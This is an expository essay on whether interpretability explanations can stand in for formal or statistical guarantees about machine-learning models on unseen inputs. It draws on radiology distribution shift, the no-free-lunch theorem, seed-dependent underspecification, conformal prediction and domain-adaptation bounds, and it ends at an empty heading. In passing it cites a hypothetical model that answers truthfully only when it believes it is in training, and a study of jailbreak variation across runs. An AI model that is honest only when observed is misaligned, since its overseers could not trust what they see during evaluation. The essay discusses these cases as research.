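# Can explanations of machine-learning models stand in for guarantees about their behaviour on unseen inputs?

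## What would a guarantee about future inputs say, and what does an explanation say?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers that an automatic procedure has fitted to examples. Most current models are neural networks. After fitting, as long as the numbers stay unchanged, a network is a fixed mathematical function. It takes an input x, such as an X-ray image or a stretch of text, and returns an output f(x), such as the probability of a disease or of each possible next word. Developers can test f on many examples, but not on every input that users will later give it. Mathematical proofs and statistical bounds are the established sources of confidence about untested inputs. Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, hope that understanding how a network works could be another source, by letting people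 predict what it will do on those inputs.

### Networks, training and testing

The fitted numbers are the network's weights, and the largest models have trillions of them. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The result for a given input is the unit's activation.

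To find the weights, developers pick a loss, a number that is high when the output is far from the wanted one. Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, the procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights w so as to lower the average

L(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays with the cross-entropy loss. The loss for a single scan is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit for a confident wrong one. The training loss is calculated only from scans in the training set.

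Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients from two American hospital systems into a training set, used 10% to tune settings and kept 20% as a test set. The test scans were new to the network but came from the same input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs reach the model. Zech and colleagues point out that applying a test result to future inputs, those that arrive once the model is in use, assumes that the test set resembles data from elsewhere. This assumption failed in their own study, where a network trained on scans from both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those systems and 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The Indiana scans are an example of distribution shift, a difference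 between the inputs in use and the inputs in training or testing.

### Two forms of guarantee

A guarantee is a statement about behaviour on a specified set or distribution of inputs that follows from stated assumptions. It comes in two forms:

- For every input x in a set X, f(x) has property P.
- For x drawn from a distribution D, P fails with probability at most p.

A typical X is the set of all images that differ from a given scan by at most a small amount at each pixel, and a typical P is that the diagnosis stays the same. Formal verification means trying to prove statements of this kind. The form with D and p usually comes from testing. If the model fails on none of 3,000 scans drawn independently from D, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Any remaining failures could still all be in patients of one kind. A statement about every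 x in X has no such gap, but it doesn't cover anything outside X.

Moving a medical classifier to a new hospital shows how much depends on X and D. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and used NIH data to set the score above which it flags each finding. With the same threshold, it flagged 42.4% of the scans that showed edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH, but 0.8% (one of 121) at Stanford Hospital. The scores had shifted relative to the threshold, although the network still ranked Stanford scans with edema above those without it most of the time (AUC over 0.82).

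If the vendor had sold this network with a guarantee of the second form, that it misses edema with probability at most 0.6 on NIH scans that show it, the guarantee would have been true before the move to Stanford and remained true despite the disaster there, because D was the distribution of NIH scans. A proof of the first form would not have helped either if X had been the images within a small pixel change of some NIH scan, since practically every Stanford scan lies outside that set. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records a meeting of researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the same complaint about computer vision in general, that work on robustness often considers only bounded pixel changes, while the disturbances in practice are things like rain and fog. Ideally, X would be "all chest X-rays", but nobody has a mathematical description of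 that set.

Many models perform nearly as well when they move to a new hospital. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, five network configurations lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUC on data from outside institutions. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies of CT and MRI models and found a median AUC drop of about 0.03, although in one study the share of healthy cases that the model correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. A guarantee for the old hospital does not let anyone predict whether the loss at a new one will be small or large.

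### What a mechanistic explanation consists of

A mechanistic explanation shows how a model's behaviour arises from the causal interactions of its internal parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes the notion from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. A list of inputs and outputs, however long, does not provide such an explanation, since many algorithms can perform the same task. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true division into parts. They think several divisions may be legitimate, and that researchers should choose among them by how well each supports prediction and control.

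A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers credit with a given behaviour. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation) has a small example, taken from work by Olah and colleagues on an image-recognition network. One unit, an "early curve detector", has a high activation at places in the image where there is a curve. A unit further on, the "late curve detector", takes in the early detector's activations over a 5-by-5 grid of neighbouring positions, each with its own weight. In symbols,

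a_late = σ( Σ wᵢⱼ · a_early(i, j) + R ),

where the sum runs over the 25 grid positions, σ is the non-linear function and R collects everything that reaches the late detector from other units. The circuit consists of the 25 weights. If the large positive ones lie along an arc, there is a natural explanation of why the late detector responds to curves: it adds up short pieces of curve that line up into a longer one.

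Researchers can test such an explanation by ablation, which means removing or overwriting an internal part and observing how the output changes. Here they would set the early detector's activations to zero and check whether the late detector stops responding to pictures of curves. If it does, the early detector matters on those pictures. But ARC observes that some other unit might act as an "anti-early curve detector" and cancel the early detector's contribution, and the 25 weights cannot exclude this. To give a guarantee, a proof would have to bound R over every input in X. ARC instead assumes that no such unit exists, and revises the conclusion if somebody points one out.

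Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. It is a major concern in surveys of the field. The 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, for example, lists telling accurate explanations from narratives that people have imposed on the network among the field's main difficulties. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, define faithfulness exactly for one common kind of explanation, a proxy model, which is a simpler model built to imitate a network or part of it. Let h be the function that one part of the network computes and g its proxy. The proxy is δ-equivalent to h on a set H of internal states if, for every v in H, each coordinate of g(v) is within δ of the same coordinate of h(v). It is faithful if δ is small enough.

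That definition is a guarantee of the first form, with H in the place of X. An explanation that is faithful on all of H has the status of a proven statement, while one checked on a sample of ordinary text has the status of a test result. Ladner and Althoff report that researchers usually check only a sample. They also found, in five families of language models, that small rewordings could change which features a proxy displayed as most active, and with them the human-readable interpretation. Some of these changes may come from the network rather than the proxy, because rewording can change what the network itself computes.

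### What an explanation could settle

The figure that the new hospital wants is the failure rate on its own patients, which is

Σₓ D_new(x) · [f(x) lacks P],

where D_new(x) is the probability that scan x turns up there and the bracket is 1 if the output lacks property P and 0 otherwise. The formula has three ingredients, f, D_new and P, and people are ignorant of each in a different way.

The obstacle with f is the amount of computation required. The weights fix the output for every possible input, and anyone can compute a single output by running the network, but nobody can run it on every input. Zech and colleagues shrank their scans to 224 by 224 pixels, and at 256 shades of grey the number of possible images of that size has about 120,000 digits. Sampling gives an average over the distribution sampled, but it does not show where the failures are. Paul Christiano gives an example from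 language models in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He can draw maths problems from a simple distribution, run GPT-5.6 on them and count how many it solves, but he has no way to predict that rate by analysing how the model works. A mechanistic explanation could reduce this ignorance because it is an account of f.

D_new is an empirical matter. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists disease prevalence, referral patterns, scanners and record systems among the things that differ between clinics, and treats a loss of performance as the expected result. Studying a model's weights will not reveal which patients will come to a hospital in Stanford or Hanoi. An explanation can at most provide conditional statements, such as that the score for edema will fall if the images are darker. Someone still has to check whether they are darker. Christiano accepts this division between learning about the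 environment and analyzing the computation, and counts separating the two among ARC's goals. In a reply to a commenter, he grants that information about the real world would have to come from learned hypotheses, which must themselves hold up on new data.

P depends on a specification, which is less firm than it looks even in radiology. Chapagai and colleagues' network did better on data from two hospitals in Hanoi than on its home NIH data, with an average AUC over ten findings of 0.893 against 0.829. They think this is consistent with cleaner labels, since five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software had extracted the NIH ones from written reports. If so, some of the difference between the hospitals came from the standard of correctness, not from f. Properties like honesty or harmlessness often have no agreed standard, and the participants in the NSF workshop all agreed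 that safety depends on context. A commenter on Christiano's post argued against him that the same behaviour can serve people's intentions in one setting and betray them in another, so no fact about the weights could determine which it does. When a different commenter asked what would preserve the intended meaning of a property on the way from explanation to loss, Christiano replied that ARC is for now working on phenomena with precise definitions. He called the question of how to refer to properties that lack a good definition the philosophically tangled part, and said his ideas on it are "far from a complete story".

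P is not entirely separate from f. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* counts a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons as unsafe. If a hospital adopts that standard, P is partly a property of how the network reaches its output, so an explanation is evidence about P as well.

### The hope and the case against it

Christiano hopes that knowing "mechanistically why a model's predictions are good on the training set" would let him "predict when the model's accuracy will deteriorate under a distributional shift", that is, when f will become less accurate because D has changed. His example is a model that gives true answers only when it classifies its situation as training.

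The pneumonia study suggests what this would look like in a more modest case. About 34% of the scans from one of the two training hospitals showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the other, and networks could identify a scan's hospital from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the pooled test scans by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network that used this shortcut would do very well on the pooled scans but lose the advantage in Indiana. Zech and colleagues tested this idea by building training sets that differed only in how unequal the two hospitals' pneumonia rates were. With a tenfold difference, the network improved on new pooled scans, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Anyone who had known beforehand that the network used this shortcut could have predicted worse performance in Indiana without seeing any scans from there.

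Still, the forecast would have been only that performance would fall, with no figure such as 0.815 and no bound on how far. The researchers also found the shortcut by experimenting with data, without tracing it through the network, and they say they could not fully assess what else differed between the hospitals. Christiano wants explanations precise enough to yield numbers. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, and says its methods do not yet succeed on even the simplest networks.

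The opposing view is that only a test or a proof can justify claims about unseen inputs. Work on medical AI leans toward this view in practice. Suleman and colleagues want validation on outside data to be mandatory. Chapagai and colleagues tried to detect a network's errors from saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that most influenced an output. Adding information from the maps to the network's own confidence never improved the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011, and they conclude that hospitals should monitor confidence instead. This result counts against saliency maps but does not test mechanistic explanations, which trace how a network's internal parts produce an output.

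There is also an argument in principle, which applies to mechanistic explanations too. An explanation is worth relying on only as far as it is faithful to the model on the inputs in question. Someone must either prove that faithfulness, in which case the guarantee comes from the proof, or check it on a sample, in which case the result is as vulnerable to distribution shift as any other test result. Ladner and Althoff's findings lend some support to the point about sampling.

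The argument is sound for explanations supported only by ablation on familiar inputs. But it assumes that proofs and samples are the only possible evidence of faithfulness, which ARC disputes. The weights are available in full, and one can reason from them about inputs that nobody has sampled, much as one expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros although nobody has proved it. According to the workshop report, formal verification has serious difficulty with large systems and with properties that have no mathematical form, and testing gives no formal guarantee. So someone who accepts only proof or testing will often have no assurance about new inputs, though that may be the right conclusion.

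## Why does fitting the training data leave behaviour on new inputs open?

Many functions can match the training examples equally well but give different outputs for other inputs. When the inputs are small enough, one can count these functions.

### Counting the functions that fit

A function that takes ten bits and returns TRUE or FALSE has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. Each input can have either answer, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. If the training data contains the correct answers for 1,000 inputs, a function that fits the data must match those answers but can return either answer for each of the other 24 inputs, so 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 functions fit perfectly.

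For any one of the 24 unseen inputs, exactly half of these functions return TRUE. The functions come in pairs that differ only on that input, because changing a function's output there gives another function that fits the labels. Each new label halves the number of functions that fit, but those left are still evenly split on every unlabelled input. After 1,023 labels, two functions remain, and they give different outputs for the last input. The 1,000 labels in this example cover 98% of the possible inputs, whereas a set of training X-rays covers practically none of the possible images.

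Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, do the same count for bowls of oatmeal, which have three yes-or-no features and are either tasty or not. After someone has tasted six of the eight kinds, four functions still fit the results. Whatever a learner predicts for the other two kinds, it gets both right under one of these functions, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth. Its average error over the four functions is therefore one half, the same as for guessing.

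### Hume and Goodman

David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reconstruction, his argument starts from the premise that all inference from observed to unobserved cases relies on a principle that nature is uniform. Logic alone cannot establish the principle, because a pattern that has held so far can break without contradiction. (Each of the 16.8 million functions fills in the 24 missing answers without contradiction.) Experience cannot establish it either, because inferring that nature will be uniform from the fact that it has been so far already relies on the principle.

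Nelson Goodman added a further difficulty in 1954. He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. Similarly, if all 1,000 labels in the ten-bit case obey the rule "TRUE if the number of ones is even", a function that obeys the rule on those 1,000 inputs and reverses it on the other 24 fits the labels as well as the rule does.

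Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss it, because somebody who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". On his view, which rule looks natural depends on the language one starts with. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the riddle arguably shows that Hume's principle is empty, because any set of observations is uniform in some respect.

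### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a result about learning algorithms that resembles Hume's conclusion. In the version for two possible labels, for every learning algorithm A and every number n of training examples smaller than the number of possible inputs,

E_{D∼U, S∼Dⁿ}[ R(A(S)) ] = 1/2.

Here D is a learning situation, meaning a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. S is a sample of n examples from D, A(S) is the function that the algorithm produces from S, and R is that function's error rate on inputs outside S. U is the uniform distribution over learning situations. In the ten-bit case, where each input has one fixed label, all 2¹⁰²⁴ target functions therefore count equally in the average.

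The result applies to sensible and silly algorithms alike. Cross-validation, a common practice, holds back part of the data and chooses the method that does best on that part. On the uniform average, it does no better than anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method that does worst. Wolpert defended this kind of conclusion again in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He imagines two scientists who select from the same set of favourite algorithms in different ways, and argues that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

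But this result depends almost entirely on the premise that all target functions are equally probable. Under that premise, the probability of TRUE on an unseen input is 2²³/2²⁴ = 1/2 whatever the 1,000 labels were, even if every one of them was TRUE, just as if each label had been set by a separate coin toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the 1995 objection by Rao and colleagues that the uniform average simply describes a universe in which learning is impossible, and trace the point back to George Boole in 1854.

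Wolpert argued that anyone who claims an advantage for an algorithm must justify a non-uniform weighting of the possible situations. He never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must justify the uniform weighting, and they doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to learning situations at all. This seems right, and it means that the claim that all algorithms are equivalent fails.

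A weaker claim still holds, and it doesn't depend on an average. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. So every such algorithm has an inductive bias. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of this as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, point out that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all of them need the same one. An algorithm can be justified relative to a local assumption that its user states openly. They grant that this assumption may itself need support from another induction, and so on without end.

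### The preference for simple functions

Neural networks do often predict new inputs well, so their bias must suit many real problems. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, attributes this to a soft preference for simple functions. The model can represent an enormous range of functions, but training favours the simpler ones among those that fit. His running example is a polynomial of high degree J,

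f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J,

for which one chooses the coefficients to minimise

misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1.

The penalty on each coefficient rises with the power of x it multiplies. If the data points lie on a straight line, many high-degree polynomials pass through all of them, but the fitted model is the line because it has the lowest penalty. If the points are pure noise, the same model uses higher powers of x to fit them.

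This explains a result that had puzzled many researchers. Image networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, yet the same kind of network does well on new images when it is trained on real labels. Wilson's polynomial behaves the same way, so a model that can fit random labels can still do well on new inputs, as long as a simple fit to the real data exists and training finds it.

The counting example differs from real training because it counted every function equally. Training searches over settings of the network's weights, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. According to Wilson, the settings that fit the data and generalise well vastly outnumber those that fit and generalise badly. He cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss. The resulting networks were competitive with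 normally trained ones on new data.

Two equally simple rules can fit the same training data and still disagree on new inputs. Suppose the training set consists of the 512 ten-bit inputs whose first two bits are equal, and the label is TRUE whenever those bits are 1. "Copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit" both fit perfectly, but they disagree on all of the other 512 inputs. A preference for simplicity rules out nearly all of the 2⁵¹² functions that fit, but it cannot determine which of these two a network has learned. Wilson's statistical bound uses the training error and the length of the function's description to limit the error on new inputs from the training distribution, so it is the same for both rules. If training treats all ten bits alike, only chance can favour one rule, through the random initial weights or the order of the examples.

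Ranking rules by length runs into Goodman's difficulty again, because the length of a description depends on the choice of programming language, as Wilson's definition makes explicit. A rule that is short in English may not be simple for a network.

### Experiments with repeated training

If chance decides which rule a network learns, then networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, should sometimes perform similarly on data like the training data but differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested this in several fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform similarly on new data from the training distribution.

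Underspecification differs from the problem in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, where recognising the hospital raised the score on the pooled scans. Every training run should tend to learn a shortcut that raises the score, so identically trained networks should share the defect. Under underspecification, a network scores the same whether or not it learns a given shortcut, and the defects can differ from run to run.

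D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. The number I of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D,

where N is the population, S the number still susceptible, β the transmission rate and D the average duration of infectiousness. Early on, S is nearly equal to N, so I grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data therefore reveal only that difference. With β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days the growth rate is 0.2 per day, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2. Yet at the peak of the epidemic about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second. Here nobody has misdescribed the disease or collected biased data. The early figures just don't contain the answer, and the forecast depends on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

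The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photo collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from a shared starting point. They tested both groups on ordinary ImageNet photos, corrupted versions of those photos, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

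| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones, but only slightly more on photos with altered brightness. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos showed no clear correlation with its accuracy on corrupted ones, so testing on ordinary photos would not have helped to identify the more robust copies. The larger network did better on all the photos, but its copies still varied in accuracy.

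Ten networks that diagnose eye disease from photographs of the retina also varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The test for the new camera had only 287 images, but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that sampling noise was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

In one language task, we can name the competing rules. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same BERT weights and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer differed. On new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training examples, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of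 the pairs on average.

McCoy and colleagues then used pairs on which a crude rule fails. The rule, which is often right on ordinary data, is to answer "follows" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some runs had more or less learned the crude rule, while others were partly sensitive to who did what to whom.

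Some failures occurred regardless of the seed. When the first sentence was passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers", and the second swapped the roles, none of the 100 runs got more than 4% right. The training data and the design of the network apparently caused this failure in every run.

### Does the problem persist?

These networks are old and small, but newer models also vary between runs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that which prompts a language model refuses depends on its individual run of pretraining, the long first phase of training. Across 150 models with a billion weights each, refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between models from the same run and at 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data.

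Other evidence suggests that larger models trained from different random seeds agree more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much such models' word predictions differed over the course of training. The predictions diverged early on, then converged again in larger models but not in the smallest. Agreement was still less reliable on rare words, which a model has seen least often in training, than on common ones.

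*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three otherwise identical runs of further training on a larger model, with 35 billion weights. All three runs reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length, but two scored near 76 on average and the third only 68.7. Because the scores differed, this is not a clean case of equally good fits. All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones, so it remains unclear how much the largest models would vary if their developers retrained them.

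### Where the choice is recorded

A general theory of training may not identify the rule a particular network has learned. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, but they expect it to describe mainly coarse statistics and average cases. A hospital or a software company needs to know about the specific network it uses.

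Training has already settled which rule that one network follows. A network's weights determine every output, so two networks that follow different rules must have different weights. McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks support this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues sorted them by whether they lay in the same basin, a region of weight settings with low loss that is separated from other such regions by higher loss. This produced essentially the same two groups as sorting them by whether they had learned the crude rule. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites further work in which such groups also differ in their internal mechanisms.

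Networks that behave alike can differ internally. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared small language models that differed only in their random seed. Their ability to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words developed in much the same way, but the components most important for it were in different layers. An explanation of one network may therefore get details wrong about another trained the same way with a different seed.

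In the ten-bit example, reading a network's weights could be enough to know how it will answer new inputs. Suppose a network with a single unit answers TRUE when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ exceeds 0.5. If w₁ is 1 and the other weights are 0, the network copies the first bit, so anyone who reads the weights knows its answers to the 512 inputs missing from training. BERT has over a hundred million weights, and nobody can read a rule off them in this way. Juneja and colleagues could see from the weights that the networks fell into two groups, but they needed McCoy and colleagues' test sentences to find out which group had learned the crude rule.

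## What must be assumed about how future inputs resemble past ones?

McCoy and colleagues could write revealing test sentences because they already suspected that models were following a particular crude rule. Developers who don't know what to look for usually test a model on a large sample of inputs and extrapolate from the results. How far they can extrapolate depends on what they assume about later inputs. Stronger assumptions give tighter bounds but are more likely to be false.

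### Independent draws from one distribution

The strongest assumption in common use is that the tests and all later uses are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the model fails on each draw with probability p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a run of n clean tests would happen less than 5% of the time. This is what "95% confidence" means here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), a note written for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and applies it to keyhole surgery. None of the published series of operations that it examines reported a patient who died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. But the series were small, so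 the true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 according to one of them and 12 in 100 according to another.

After a million tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. If a single failure would be a disaster, developers might want a 95% chance of no failure in N uses. The failure rate then has to be below about 0.05/N, and showing that takes about 60N tests without a failure, or sixty tests for every future use.

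The tests must also be independent. Suppose the million tests consist of 1,000 questions, each in 1,000 wordings, and the model gets either all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong. Then there are only 1,000 independent tests, and the bound rises to 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion uses.

### Exchangeability

A slightly weaker assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past and future cases is equally probable. A hundred patients picked at random from a hospital's list are exchangeable but not independent, since picking one patient rules out picking her again. Conformal prediction uses exchangeability to put a margin of error around any model's predictions. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a common version. The user runs the finished model on n fresh cases with known answers,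 records the size of each error, and takes the error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the margin. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. The error on the next case is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the hundred errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin. This argument does not depend on how the model works. However, the guarantee is an average over cases, so the margin can be much too small for one kind of patient if it is larger than necessary for the others.

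Barber and colleagues also calculated how much coverage, the probability that the true answer lies within the margin, can fall when exchangeability fails. If the cases are independent, and each old case's distribution is within total variation distance t of the new case's, coverage falls by at most about 2t. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. With t = 0.03, a 90% margin still covers at least 84% of new cases. But t is rarely known in advance. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of a version that gave fixed weights to past cases stayed close to it.

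Developers can also break exchangeability by changing a model's settings, even if the inputs stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed two settings of trained language models between calibration and use. These were the numerical precision of the stored weights and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Across eight models, four benchmarks and twelve configurations, they found that checking coverage under the same settings as calibration can substantially overstate the coverage in use. A developer who relies on a conformal guarantee therefore has to assume that both f and the distribution of inputs are unchanged.

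### Inputs that become more common

Suppose that the input distribution does change, but no input becomes more than B times as likely in use as in testing. Then D_use(x) ≤ B · D_test(x) for every x, and adding up over the inputs on which the model fails gives

Σₓ D_use(x) · [f fails on x] ≤ B · Σₓ D_test(x) · [f fails on x].

The failure rate therefore grows at most B-fold. With B = 100, the million clean tests are consistent with up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The worst case occurs when the inputs on which the model fails are the ones that became a hundred times as likely. To bring the bound back to 3,000, the developers would need a hundred million clean tests.

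They can do better if they know the ratio D_use(x)/D_test(x) for each input, not only its maximum, because they can then weight each test result by its ratio. Conformal prediction also has a weighted form, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that its coverage stays approximately right as long as the weights approximate the true ratios. For language models, these ratios have to be estimated from the prompts. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates them from numerical summaries of the prompts' meaning, and reports better coverage than the standard method on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, when the subject area changes.

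No weighting helps with inputs that had zero probability in testing. The ratio is then infinite, so no finite B exists and the bound no longer applies. Questions about news events that happened after the tests are one example. If such inputs make up 1% of uses, the model could fail on all of them, which would be ten million failures in a billion uses, no matter how many tests it passed. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), such gaps in coverage are typical of many high-dimensional problems, where each input, such as an image, consists of many numbers.

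### Estimating the difference without labels

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that doesn't require every future input to have been possible in testing. It applies to yes-or-no classifiers. The source is the distribution for which correct labels are available, and the target is the one that the classifier will meet in use. For every rule h in a class H of possible rules,

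target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

Testing can measure the source error. The divergence d compares the two input distributions. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair. Checking whether two rules disagree doesn't require correct answers, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate d. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

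To prove the bound, let h* be the best single rule. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. With a source error of 2%, a ½d of 10 percentage points and a λ of 3%, the target error is at most 15%.

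For large networks, even d is hard to estimate. The bound's sampling correction grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different labellings the rules in H can produce. If the VC dimension is 100 million, reducing this correction to 10 percentage points takes about ten trillion unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

λ includes the error of h* on the target, which nobody can measure without correct labels for target inputs. A hospital can collect unlabelled scans at a new site in a morning, but radiologists must label them before it can estimate λ. Once it has those labels, it can measure the network's own error at the site directly and has much less need for a bound. Inputs that will only arrive next year can't be labelled yet, so anyone applying the bound to them has to assume the size of λ.

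In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered a learner that has labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, and can assume covariate shift, which means that the correct label for any given input stays the same. They proved that without some further assumption, neither a small λ nor a small d is enough on its own, whatever method the learner uses.

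The ten-bit example shows why d must be small. The first two bits were equal in every training input, so "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit" both fitted. If one of these rules is correct and the first two bits differ in every later input, λ is zero, because the correct rule makes no errors. But the two rules always agree on the source and always disagree on the target, so ½d is 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

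Ben-David and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with points at equal intervals along a line. The odd-numbered points form the source and are all labelled 0, while the even-numbered points form the target and are all labelled 1. H contains the rules that answer 1 up to some threshold and 0 beyond it. Two such rules disagree only on the stretch between their thresholds, and any stretch contains about the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so d is tiny. No point's label changes, yet a rule that fits the source perfectly is wrong on nearly all of the target, because λ is close to 1.

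The general proof uses two labellings that agree on the source and are opposite on the target. The learner gets the same data under both, so it cannot determine which is correct. Its target error rates under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. This is the no-free-lunch argument applied only to the target. Weighting the source data to resemble the target can also increase the error. Ben-David and colleagues construct two tasks that differ only in their target labels. Weighting reduces the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

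More data of the same kind does not solve the problem of future inputs differing from past ones. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how past (source) and future (target) inputs are related, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

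### Relations that stay the same

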